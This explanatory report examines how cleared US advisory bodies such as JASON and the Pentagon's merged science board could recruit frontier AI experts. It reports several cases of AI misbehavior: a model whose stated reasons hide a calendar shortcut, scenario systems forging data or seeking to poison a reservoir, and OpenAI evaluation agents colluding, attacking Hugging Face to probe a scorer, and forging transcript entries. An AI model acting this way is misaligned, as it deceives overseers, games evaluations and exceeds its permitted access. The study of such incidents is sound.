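# Recruiting frontier AI experts to cleared national-security advisory bodies

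## What a cleared advisory body is and whom it needs

A cleared advisory body is a standing group of outside experts who may see classified information and advise a government sponsor without making its decisions. The United States has used such groups since the early Cold War. Their main purpose is to supply criticism that secret work otherwise lacks. An engineer who designs a secret sensor cannot publish the design, so outsiders can't find mistakes in it, and a small community of people who all know each other can go on believing in something that doesn't work.

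Secret programs now also use artificial intelligence, and advisory bodies need members who understand the most advanced models to criticize that use from outside. Few people with this knowledge can easily join, for reasons that have to do with how these bodies get their members. Two American examples do this in nearly opposite ways.

### JASON

JASON (named after the Greek myth, not an acronym) began in January 1960, after Sputnik, when around 20 atomic physicists got together to advise the government on nuclear matters. The science writer Ann Finkbeiner described how it works in a 2011 *Nature* article, *JASON past, present, and future*. The members, most of them academics, meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, and answer questions from five to ten government agencies. Questions must be specific and answerable, and answers must rest on equations and scientific first principles.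 JASON stays out of policy. Half to three-quarters of its studies are classified, and all members hold top-secret clearances.

One sponsor told Finkbeiner that giving JASON an unworkable technology was like throwing raw meat to a lion. In one study, JASON found that a rail gun, which uses an electric current to fire projectiles along metal rails, could shoot farther and faster than ordinary artillery, but that nobody was going to make one small enough to fit on a tank. The Pentagon canceled the army's program.

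JASON's management, which appoints itself, invites new members without the government choosing them, and they stay as long as they like unless management asks them to leave. The government pays for JASON through a contractor, which has been the nonprofit MITRE Corporation. MITRE's contract, worth up to about $47 million according to Defense Daily, covers management and logistics, and individual studies are ordered separately under it. The contractor's duties include managing security clearances and running the secure rooms, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). Members earned $850 a day in 2004, perhaps a tenth of what industry would have paid them for consulting.

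JASON also guards its independence in small matters. *JASON facilities requirements* (2021), a Pentagon document for bidders, notes that the government does not control JASON's charter and that, as far as the government understands, moving the summer site requires a members' vote.

### The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board

In early 2026, the Pentagon merged the 70-year-old Defense Science Board with the decade-old Defense Innovation Board to form the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board (Defense One, *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*, 2026). The new Board is a federal advisory committee, a group of advisers set up under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). That law requires a public charter and, unless an exemption applies, open meetings.

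The *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (Department of War, 2026), dated February 2026 and issued under the Pentagon's newer secondary name, limits the Board to 40 members and requires the secretary or deputy secretary to approve each one. Terms run from one to four years, with annual renewal. *DOW Names New Science, Technology & Innovation Board Members* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Secretary Pete Hegseth had approved 33 people by June 2026.

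Members who do not already work for the government serve as special government employees (SGEs). An SGE is a temporary federal employee who is expected to work at most 130 days a year and is subject to somewhat lighter ethics rules than permanent staff. The Board's members are unpaid but receive travel expenses.

They also work under close government control. The Board takes up specific written tasks from the secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering, and it may not advise on individual purchases. A government official calls every meeting, approves the agenda, attends from start to finish and can adjourn the meeting. Subcommittees report only to the full Board, so a subcommittee member who finds something alarming cannot take it straight to a Pentagon official. The Board expires after two years unless the Pentagon renews it.

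### What the difference amounts to

JASON chooses its own members, which protects its judgment. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that follows government secrecy, argued in 2020 that nobody can skew JASON's studies by appointing political allies or people of dubious qualifications, because officials do not make the appointments. That seems right, but sponsors can still withdraw their funding. Around 2001 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, told JASON to admit three people. JASON replied that they did not meet its criteria, and DARPA, which provided nearly half of JASON's budget, ended its funding. A higher Pentagon office then funded the group, and in 2011 Finkbeiner judged that its position "now seems secure". In 2019 the Pentagon tried to drop JASON again. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, sponsored it for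 a while, and Congress directed the Pentagon to keep using the group.

JASON still depends on one temporary contract at a time. In March 2026, the Pentagon's research and engineering office gave MITRE a one-year order for JASON support, which HigherGov lists as worth up to $7.0 million. The underlying contract was due to expire that August, and in May the Pentagon sought organizations interested in a successor contract. The notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, describes a group of about 70 scholars and limits the competition to university-affiliated and federally funded research centers, citing the need for unbiased research.

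Each arrangement has an obvious weakness as a way to bring in AI specialists. A secretary of war could approve several for the Board in one afternoon, but could also let them go at the next annual renewal if their advice was unwelcome. JASON could protect a member who brings bad news, but its management has to want that person first, and the DARPA episode suggests that JASON reacts badly to outside pressure to admit someone.

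### Clearance and need to know

Before members of either group can work on a secret question, the government has to grant two separate permissions. The first is a security clearance, an official finding that a person is eligible for classified information up to a stated level, such as secret or top secret. Some intelligence has further access controls, and a person with a top-secret clearance and access to that material has TS/SCI (top secret/sensitive compartmented information). The second is need to know, a decision that a cleared person's work requires a particular secret. For example, a top-secret clearance does not entitle a JASON member who is studying how plutonium ages to see files on a spy satellite.

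JASON's building has to hold material at several of these levels, including intelligence and nuclear weapons data. The Board's charter does not require clearances, but it lets the Board close meetings under federal exemptions, including one for classified defense matters. The Board held a three-day closed meeting in May 2026 at a test-range operations center in Huntsville, Alabama, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting*.

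### A question such a body might get

The most capable AI models come from a handful of companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People in the field call these companies labs, as distinct from national laboratories, which are government research sites such as Los Alamos. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and of detecting when it does not.

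Suppose a classified missile-warning system includes a language model. The model takes in satellite and radar reports and gives the duty officer a verdict, "launch" or "false alarm", with a short written reason. One night the verdict is "false alarm", and the reason given is that the heat signature is too faint for a rocket. This sounds sensible, and the officer accepts it.

The model may instead have learned to answer "false alarm" whenever the calendar shows an exercise, perhaps because most false alarms in the training data happened during scheduled exercises. It may cite heat signatures only because the people who graded its explanations preferred ones that did. If so, its explanations don't describe how it reaches its verdicts, and a real launch during an exercise could go unannounced.

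An investigator can test for this by changing only the calendar entry and running the model again. If the verdict flips but the explanation still refers to heat, the explanation has left out something that helped determine the verdict. The investigator can also vary only the heat reading. If the verdict stays the same, heat had little effect on it, at least in that case.

That is easy once somebody suspects the calendar. The expert is needed to know which of thousands of inputs to suspect, to judge whether the model behaves the same way in testing as in use, and to predict whether retraining will remove the shortcut or only make the explanations more convincing. An outsider cannot do this from a public description of the system, because how faint a signal the satellites can detect is presumably a closely guarded secret.

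JASON accepts questions like "How often does the stated reason fail to account for the verdict, and under what conditions?" It would turn down "Should AI have any part in missile warning?" because that is a policy question. The Board could take a broader question, but it could not advise the Pentagon on whether to buy one company's model.

### Who would ask

An obvious customer is the Pentagon's AI office. Until November 2026 it was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and its job was to speed up the department's "adoption of data, analytics, and artificial intelligence" (the office's *Leadership* page). It became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, according to the official release cited in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name follows a September 2026 executive order that required federal agencies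 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) points out that the change marks no technical milestone. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human abilities in general, and the office has not announced such a system.

The office does run software that soldiers depend on. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and supports command decisions. If a model inside such a system gave false reasons for its outputs, the office would have cause to find out. But it has become harder for outsiders to tell who in the office would make the request. Vincent found that its redesigned website listed only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running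 Maven.

Stanley's office reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary moved it there in August 2025 to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Michael also established the new Board, can give it written tasks, and passes its advice to the secretary. The March order for JASON's support also came from his office. So the official responsible for getting AI into use quickly is also the one best placed to commission an awkward study of it. He might well want one, and sponsors told Finkbeiner that they don't go to JASON unless they really want the answer. But an official who would rather not know can choose not to ask, because the Board works on written tasks and JASON on studies that a sponsor pays for.

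Other agencies could ask JASON for studies instead. The intelligence community is a longtime JASON customer, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, now also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump formed to coordinate federal AI work. Michael is also a member, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports. In 2019, the National Nuclear Security Administration was planning a JASON study on the cybersecurity of operating equipment, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA*. A study of an AI model inside such equipment would be a modest extension of that topic.

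Congress can also require a review. It has sometimes withheld money for nuclear stockpile programs until JASON reviewed them, and it mandated the Board's first task, on a missile test range at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The other early task that the Pentagon announced for the Board concerns software delivery, and neither task is about alignment.

### Three requirements on one person

For the warning-system study, a useful member has to know the subject, be cleared to hear the secrets involved, and be free to judge. Being free to judge means having no stake in the answer and no employer or patron who can punish an unwelcome one. The Board's charter sets a similar requirement for its subcommittee members, who are to use their "own best judgment" without representing any particular point of view.

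It is quite possible to meet any two of these requirements and fail the remaining one. Consider three imaginary candidates:

- An engineer at the lab that built the model knows how it was trained and already has a clearance, because she works on the lab's government contracts. Most of her savings are in the lab's shares. She is not free to judge.
- A university researcher has found exactly this fault in several public models and owns no stock in anything. He is a Canadian citizen, and noncitizens cannot in general hold a US clearance. He may not hear the secrets.
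- A retired physicist from a national laboratory has held a top-secret clearance for 30 years and has no financial interest in any AI company. She has never trained a language model or tested one. She does not know the subject.

The problem is harder to fix because different people decide on each requirement, and none of them can make up for another's refusal. JASON's management or the secretary judges whether a candidate is expert enough. Security officials decide on the clearance, and ethics officials or the contractor look into conflicts of interest.

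A board has dozens of members and can, to some extent, combine their strengths instead of relying on one person who satisfies all three. The physicist could show the Canadian an unclassified version of the problem, without the calendar and the satellites, and ask him what he would check. But whoever writes that version has to know which details can be removed without spoiling the question. In the example, the detail that mattered was an entry in an exercise calendar. A person who had never seen a model pick up a shortcut from its training data would very likely have left it out.

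## What frontier AI expertise is and who has it

Frontier AI expertise is working knowledge of how labs train and test the most capable current models, including unreleased ones, and how those models fail. Textbooks cover some of this knowledge, but only a few employees of a single company know other parts. Most questions that reach a cleared advisory body require only some of it.

### Four kinds of knowledge

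General machine learning expertise, which universities teach, is knowledge of how a model learns from data and how to measure its errors. An adviser with this background can tell whether a contractor tested an image-recognition system on pictures from its training data, which would make the score meaningless. Many of the Pentagon's questions about AI are probably of this sort.

Published alignment research covers how models develop behavior that nobody intended and how to detect this behavior. One documented failure is the backdoor, a hidden behavior that a specific trigger switches on. Another is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matches what its developers want during training but not in other situations. The calendar shortcut in the missile-warning example is a closely related failure. Someone who knows this literature would think to look for it, even if they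 had never worked at a lab.

The knowledge people gain by working on the largest training runs is harder to get from reading. People who have it know which oddities in a half-trained model tend to go away, which rewards a model will learn to game, and what a repair is likely to break. If a sponsor asks whether retraining will remove the calendar shortcut, they can describe what happened the last few times somebody tried it. They are also the people to ask whether a foreign program with a given number of chips could have trained the model it claims to have.

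Knowledge of unreleased models means knowing what the models now under test inside a lab can do and what they have already done wrong. It matters most for questions about the near future. Suppose that in early July 2026 the Pentagon had asked whether a sealed test network could contain AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI has since said that one of its models first gained administrator access to an internal software repository on June 26, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how they misbehave. An adviser who knew about that incident would have given a better answer.

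A single problem can call for several of these. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), from the think tank Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), describes a set of imaginary crises. In one, which resembles the missile-warning case, a classified Pentagon system raises the threat level for two task forces in the Indo-Pacific. When operators ask why, it produces forged satellite data, and it passes its assessments to senior officials as though human analysts had already checked them. After months of learning from live data, the model has begun to treat minor exercises as the start of a full-scale attack.

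A general machine-learning specialist could find that drift. Working out why the system hid its reasoning requires alignment research, and judging whether a repair will hold requires experience training models. The scenario doesn't seem to need anyone who knows what the labs will release next year.

The government already evaluates open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without inside knowledge from their developers. NIST reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated one such model, China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI later assessed another, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June. Outsiders can test these models for as long as they like, but they may still not know what data the models were trained on.

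### Where the people work

LawAI also tried to map who has the relevant skills by interviewing current and former federal officials, consulting experts outside government and searching public information. It looked for "AI security talent", which covers more than alignment. The eight categories include people who defend models against hackers, trace contaminated training data and monitor computing hardware. LawAI was considering emergencies in which the government needs people within days or weeks, rather than standing advisory roles.

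LawAI acknowledges that its map has large gaps and calls any map of experts outside government a best guess. The map covers only US citizens, which leaves out a significant share of the experts working in the country. Interviewees said that the government has no complete database of its own cleared AI specialists, and companies are reluctant to describe their staff. People also change jobs so often that the distribution of experts changes from one quarter to the next.

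With those reservations, it found most of the expertise in private companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ hundreds of alignment, safety and security researchers. CAISI, which one interviewee considered the government's leading group for assessing AI, had just over 20 staff, not all of them technical.

One participant thought the national laboratories had more expertise than people generally realize, though the laboratories also had trouble recruiting. Universities have strong theorists and many doctoral students who do not yet own shares in an AI lab. Nonprofits such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI are small but highly specialized. LawAI suspects more of their staff are citizens because small organizations find it harder to sponsor visas. Federally funded research centers such as MITRE and RAND have the highest share of cleared staff, at least compared with private companies.

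The government can call on somewhat more expertise than CAISI's size suggests. CAISI leads a taskforce that brings in experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and elsewhere, and that was still growing in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

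Nobody has taken a proper census of alignment researchers, but two other counts try to put numbers on parts of the field. The broader one, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025, shortly before LawAI's map. It estimates that about 600 people worldwide, counted as full-time equivalents, worked on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 or so worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters. Its figures for individual employers include these:

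| Employer | Technical safety staff, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 |
| METR | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Redwood Research | 10 |
| University groups, added together | about 130 |

Taken at face value, the estimate puts 85 people at the three labs, about one in seven of the total, which is hard to reconcile with LawAI's "hundreds". The estimate comes largely from visits to organizations' websites, and it counts one group, Apart Research, twice. A commenter on the forum pointed out that it counts people who work at organizations with an AI safety label, so it misses academics who do the same research under another name. He expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting. The total also includes people who are not obvious candidates for an American board, such as the 50 at the British government's institute and 10 in a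 group at Peking University.

The later count covers only labs. It appears in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to tell Olson how many safety staff they had, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at the four labs, including 119 at Anthropic. The labs had more than 11,000 employees in total.

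Glass.ai counted generously, including security staff, people who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, temporary fellows and people who report software bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates too low, but didn't provide better ones. Anthropic said Glass.ai's figure for the company "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing risks from advanced AI.

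The two counts differ by a factor of three for Anthropic alone. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, and part may come from six months of hiring. Most likely, a few hundred people at the large labs work on safety in a broad sense, and a smaller number work on alignment specifically. Several hundred more do technical safety work elsewhere, so the labs employ a large share of the field but not all of it. The counts don't show who holds a clearance or could get one.

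### The argument for lab staff only

Someone might look at these numbers and say that the people outside the labs don't really count. The argument has three premises:

1. The knowledge that matters most is unpublished.
2. It ages fast, so people who leave a lab soon fall behind.
3. Outsiders cannot acquire it.

If all three claims are true, only people who work at a lab today can give credible advice. LawAI makes a claim similar to the one about ageing, that people working at the technological frontier typically have the most current expertise. But it is explaining why the government should borrow outside experts in a crisis instead of keeping hundreds of specialists on permanent staff, and it wants those experts to come from universities and nonprofits too.

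The argument relies on an assumption in the phrase "matters most". Assessing an open-weight model from China or a shortcut in an existing warning system may not require unpublished knowledge. The argument therefore applies, at most, to questions about large-scale training and about models that labs have not yet released.

Even within the labs, "lab staff" is too broad a category. Glass.ai counts only about 3 percent of employees at the four labs as working on safety. An engineer who makes training cheaper may know the largest training runs very well but never have investigated why a model gave a false explanation. An Anthropic researcher has no particular reason to know what OpenAI is testing this month.

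The claim that the key knowledge is unpublished is partly true. According to Olson's column, the labs typically refuse to say how they develop their most powerful models or what data they use, and a Stanford study in late 2025 suggested that they had become more secretive. They publish much more about how models fail. For example, LawAI cited research on Anthropic's website as its source for a model with a backdoor and for a model that conceals its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore learn some of what the labs know about failures, though not whatever the labs have chosen to withhold.

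### Three outsiders at OpenAI

The claim that outsiders cannot acquire the unpublished part got an unusual test in August 2026. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through shared software. Around 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked.

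OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the same document as METR's report, so it does not independently confirm METR's findings. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) refers to technical reports from two independent firms, but METR and Redwood published a single investigation.

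The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They read or searched about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded the agents' actions and their raw chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it acts. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. METR took no payment.

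Most of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the investigators gained the kind of knowledge that outsiders supposedly can't get. They established how the agents divided the work and why they joined the attack. They also found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained forged entries, in which an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another.

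The investigators also improved the evidence. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. After the investigators noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check the larger set, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity.

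Some things remained out of reach:

- They could not run the internal model to see how it would behave under other conditions. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.
- They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request data from it.
- The agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and how to correct it, whether the company's safeguards were adequate, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.
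- The scope ended on July 13, although OpenAI has said that agents went on compromising its own systems after that date.

A different problem was that most transcripts were too long for a person to read through, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. About 5 percent of the attacking agents had run on that model. METR found that the model made mistakes and often took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had lied. OpenAI's own staff would presumably have had just as much text to read, so this weakness doesn't come from being an outsider.

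OpenAI also had considerable control over the result. It set the dates, agreed the seven questions and could remove any nonpublic information from the published report, including context about how it had trained the internal model. METR says that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the report's copy on the discussion site LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that federal accident investigators get after a plane crash. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

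Outsiders can acquire at least some lab knowledge. Three people who did not work for OpenAI learned a great deal about an unreleased model in six days. But they were unusually well prepared. A university professor with no practice in reading agent transcripts might have spent the six days learning to read them, and even these three misunderstood a recurring name on the message board until their last visit.

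Outsiders can't acquire the knowledge without the lab's consent. A cleared advisory body would also need that consent, since a security clearance gives no right to a company's trade secrets. If the lab agreed, the body could question its employees without making them members, much as the investigators questioned the nine researchers.

### How fast the knowledge ages

The investigation did not give anyone experience of training large models, and it's hard to see how a short visit could. People probably have to get that experience by working at a lab or somewhere with comparable computers. Former lab employees also have it, so it matters how long they stay useful after they leave.

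Knowledge of particular models goes out of date quickly. An OpenAI employee who spent June 2026 studying how the internal research model behaved became an expert on a system that nobody was running by late August. In November 2025, LawAI noted that the national laboratories had access to OpenAI's o-series models through a partnership. By July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and on the more persistent internal model. An adviser who knew only the o-series could easily have underestimated what hundreds of agents would do together.

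The message boards give a rough idea of how far ahead an insider can be. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up improvised boards since at least May 2026. A researcher who left OpenAI in April would have missed this but could have caught up from public documents by the end of August. On this one point, current staff had a head start of three or four months at most, and less if they did not notice the boards right away. The head start might have lasted much longer if the break-in had not forced the matter into the open.

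Published alignment research goes out of date more slowly. In one of LawAI's scenarios, a drug-discovery agent designs a toxic compound and tries to get it into a reservoir. LawAI cites work on goal misgeneralization from 2021 to explain how an agent might acquire such a goal. Researchers have since found new examples and better tests, but someone who learned the idea in 2021 would still recognize the problem.

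Experience with training runs presumably falls somewhere in between. The field's growth suggests indirectly that people can become useful fairly quickly. If the number of technical safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, at least half of those working in 2025 had joined in the previous three years. METR was only about three years old when it examined OpenAI's agents. A former lab researcher who did nothing else for three years would therefore probably lose much of his advantage over newcomers, but few would do nothing else. Many could keep testing public models at a nonprofit or a university.

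How current an adviser has to be also depends on the system being studied. Suppose an advisory body consults a researcher about the missile-warning model in autumn 2026, and the researcher left a lab that February, as the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team did. The military would probably have needed months to test and approve the model, so it could well date from before the researcher left. The researcher is current enough for that study. To advise on what AI agents could do to a classified network next year, the same person would need a briefing from people still inside the labs. METR's investigators learned the main facts of one incident in six days, and someone who has worked on large training runs would be well placed to judge what those facts imply.

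## Who sits on the existing boards: fields, ages and turnover

JASON began as a group of physicists, and physicists still made up half of it in 2019. The Pentagon's new Science, Technology, and Innovation Board appears to have proportionally fewer physicists, and most of its members have had long careers in defense. Neither group seems to publish its members' ages, so any claim that the members are mostly older rests on scattered evidence.

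### JASON's members

Finkbeiner's 2019 article in *Science* gives the fullest recent description of JASON's membership. The group then had about 65 members, half of them physicists. Two to five young scientists joined each year, and 9 of the 23 members who had joined since 2010 were women. The oldest people she named were senior advisers, so their ages are a poor guide to those of the rest of the group.

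If half of JASON's members were physicists, about 32 came from other fields, and some of them had risen to senior positions. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who was about to take over as JASON's head in 2011, had been a member for 14 years, according to Physics Today's *Exploring JASON's past, present, and future* (2011).

Published counts of JASON's members are hard to reconcile. It had 50 members in 2002, according to the Nautilus Institute, a security think tank. Later counts are 30 to 40 in 2011 (Physics Today), 65 in 2019 (Finkbeiner) and about 70 this year (the contract notice). If JASON had 40 members in 2011 and nobody left, even 23 newcomers would have brought it only to 63. Some counts probably include senior advisers, or members who rarely turn up, while others don't. No newer breakdown by field seems to be public.

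JASON's recruiting tends to preserve its existing mix of fields, because members choose new members and people mostly know others in their own field. A group that is half physicists will hear about a promising young physicist from several people. An alignment researcher at a small nonprofit will come up only if someone has read her work, which may have appeared at a machine-learning conference or in a blog post.

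The six-week summer session in La Jolla further limits who can serve. It suits professors, who usually have no classes then. It suits parents of small children less well, and lab employees would have to ask for six weeks of leave. An OpenAI safety researcher would have had trouble attending in July 2026, when the company's agents were attacking Hugging Face.

In 2011, Joyce considered attendance JASON's biggest challenge because many members had other obligations and came only sporadically. The number of people working on a summer's studies is therefore smaller than the membership, perhaps much smaller. An AI specialist with a demanding job elsewhere could easily become another member who rarely attends.

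### How long renewal would take

Suppose JASON decided that a third of its members, about 22 of 65, should be AI specialists. Assume that it has none today, which is the worst case, that its total size stays fixed, and that no specialist leaves after joining. Each new specialist then replaces a departing member from another field. The number of years needed to reach the target is 22 divided by the number of specialists who join each year.

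| New members a year | Years if all are AI specialists | Years if a third are AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | about 13 |
| 2.4 | about 9 | about 27 |
| 2 | 11 | 33 |

The middle row roughly matches the pace at which JASON admitted its 23 newcomers between 2010 and 2019. That pace is near the bottom of Finkbeiner's range of two to five, so the longer waits are more realistic than the shorter ones. It's also hard to imagine JASON admitting only AI specialists for nine years and turning away every biologist and materials scientist.

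Assuming that no specialist leaves understates the waits. If specialists leave at the same rate as everyone else, and only specialists join, the wait rises to about 5 years with five entrants a year and about 13 years with two. If only a third of entrants are specialists, the specialists' share of the group approaches one third but never reaches it, because some of the new specialists replace others who have left.

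Letting the group grow doesn't speed things up either. If nobody left, JASON would need 33 specialists to make up a third of a group of 98, which would take between 6.6 and 16.5 years even if only specialists joined.

Slow recruitment is also a problem because some knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. If JASON admitted two specialists a year, the first would have been members for about a decade by the time the last of the 22 joined.

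But a third is a demanding target, and a useful study of one warning system might need only two or three people who understand how models fail. At five entrants a year, JASON could admit three alignment researchers next year and still have room for two others. JASON's overall character will change slowly at that rate, but adding a few specialists doesn't have to be slow if its management wants them. JASON refused the three people DARPA tried to place in it, even though they would have been only about 6 percent of a 50-member group.

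### The Pentagon's merged board

The Pentagon's Science, Technology and Innovation Board gets its members very differently, and it got most of them within four months. Hegseth approved the merger of the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board into this new board on January 29, 2026. In the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), officials presented the merger as a move away from an "alphabet‑soup era of indecisive overlapping groups." The Defense Science Board had worked on hard technical problems, while the Defense Innovation Board brought in private-sector business practices, according to the new board's website. The site also lists the use of generative AI among recent study topics.

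The merged Board had 18 members by early February, as Jane Edwards reported in *Mitch Nikolich, James Gosler Join DOW Science, Technology & Innovation Board* (2026). A second round of 15 appointments brought the total to 33, which Edwards reported on May 28.

On the Department of War's official list of 33 members, 12 of the 18 people appointed in the first round are listed with a PhD, compared with only three of the 15 appointed in the second. Eight members, from both rounds, are listed with a retired military rank. The second round doesn't look like a search for researchers, although a person can be very good at training AI models without a doctorate.

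Public biographies give enough detail to roughly classify 13 of the original 18 members. The table below sorts them by the field of their highest degree, or by career where that is more informative. Most of the information comes from the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's own profiles, such as *Thomas Mooney*, *Bruce Jette* and *Alec Bierbauer* (2026). ARPA-H, the federal health research agency that Jackson directs, lists her degree on its page *Alicia Jackson*.

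| Field | Members, with employer or main career |
|---|---|
| Physics and nuclear engineering | Michael Anastasio (retired national laboratory director), Jim Galambos (Golden Dome missile-defense program), Dan Javorsek (Scientific Systems, a defense company) |
| Electrical engineering | John Betz (MITRE), Milan Nikolich (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory), Bryant Wysocki (his own research firm) |
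| Other engineering and materials science | Gary Butler (Camgian, a defense AI company), Alicia Jackson (ARPA-H), Thomas Mooney (federal project management) |
| Computer science and cybersecurity | Victoria Coleman (University of California, Berkeley), James Gosler (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory) |
| Intelligence and military purchasing | Alec Bierbauer (formerly CIA), Bruce Jette (formerly the Army's head of acquisition) |

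Three of the 13 trained in physics or nuclear engineering, or four counting Nikolich, the Board's chair, who concentrated on plasma physics in his electrical engineering degrees. Either way, the share is smaller than JASON's half. Four members are at a university or a nonprofit research center, three work at companies and two run government programs. The other four made their careers mainly in government or its national laboratories. The table lists no affiliation with a lab that trains frontier models.

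These 13 are all from the round with more doctorates, so the whole Board may have a smaller share of scientists than the table suggests.

### Who on the Board knows machine learning

One of the 13, Butler, clearly has a record in machine-learning research, which should mean having done such research, not just having run an office that funded it. Before he founded Camgian in 2006, he worked at the technology company BBN on neural networks that classify signals, and he used genetic algorithms to improve them. A genetic algorithm produces many variants of a design, scores each one and creates the next batch from the best. The work led to a patent, according to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Gary Butler*. This research is about 20 years old or more and long predates today's language models.

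Wysocki is a borderline case. According to the Board's *Bryant Wysocki*, he has contributed to neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware loosely modeled on the brain. Counting him would bring the total to two.

Several others have managed AI work. Javorsek led DARPA programs in which AI maneuvered aircraft in combat, and he has an active top-secret clearance, according to the Board's *Dan Javorsek* (2026). Nikolich was responsible for the Pentagon's machine-learning research, as well as directed-energy weapons, quantum science and many other areas, according to the Board's *Milan (Mitch) Nikolich* (2026). Coleman, a computer scientist and former director of DARPA, also ran Atlas AI, a start-up that applies AI to sustainable development, according to the Board's *Victoria Coleman*.

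These five could probably handle many of the Pentagon's ordinary questions about AI, but their profiles mention neither language models nor research on why AI systems pursue the wrong goals. The word "alignment" in Coleman's profile refers to bringing Air Force scientists closer to the military's needs.

A few members' careers give clues about their ages. Betz finished his first degree in 1976, according to the Board's *John Betz*, so he is probably over 70. Gosler has more than five decades of experience in technical leadership, as Edwards reported. Anastasio retired as director of Los Alamos in 2011, according to the Board's *Michael Anastasio*. Three people are too few to estimate an average age, and some of their colleagues are probably much younger. For advice on AI, how recently a member has done technical work matters more than the member's age.

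### How the Pentagon finds its advisers

The Science, Technology and Innovation Board's nomination process favors people whom officials already know. Under the membership plan attached to its *Charter*, the under secretary for research and engineering asks the Board's staff and senior Pentagon officials for names. The official who runs the Board's meetings shortens the list. The under secretary then reviews it with the secretary's White House liaison, lawyers check it, and the secretary or deputy secretary approves the appointments.

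The results suggest that the same people move from board to board, and a researcher who has never worked with the Pentagon has no obvious way to join them. At least four of the 13 had already served on the Defense Science Board: Anastasio, Betz, Coleman and Gosler. Gosler had also advised the National Security Agency and sat on the Naval Studies Board. Betz served on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board from 2004 to 2012 and chaired it for three of those years, when it had 52 members, according to *John Betz*, a profile on the government's GPS website.

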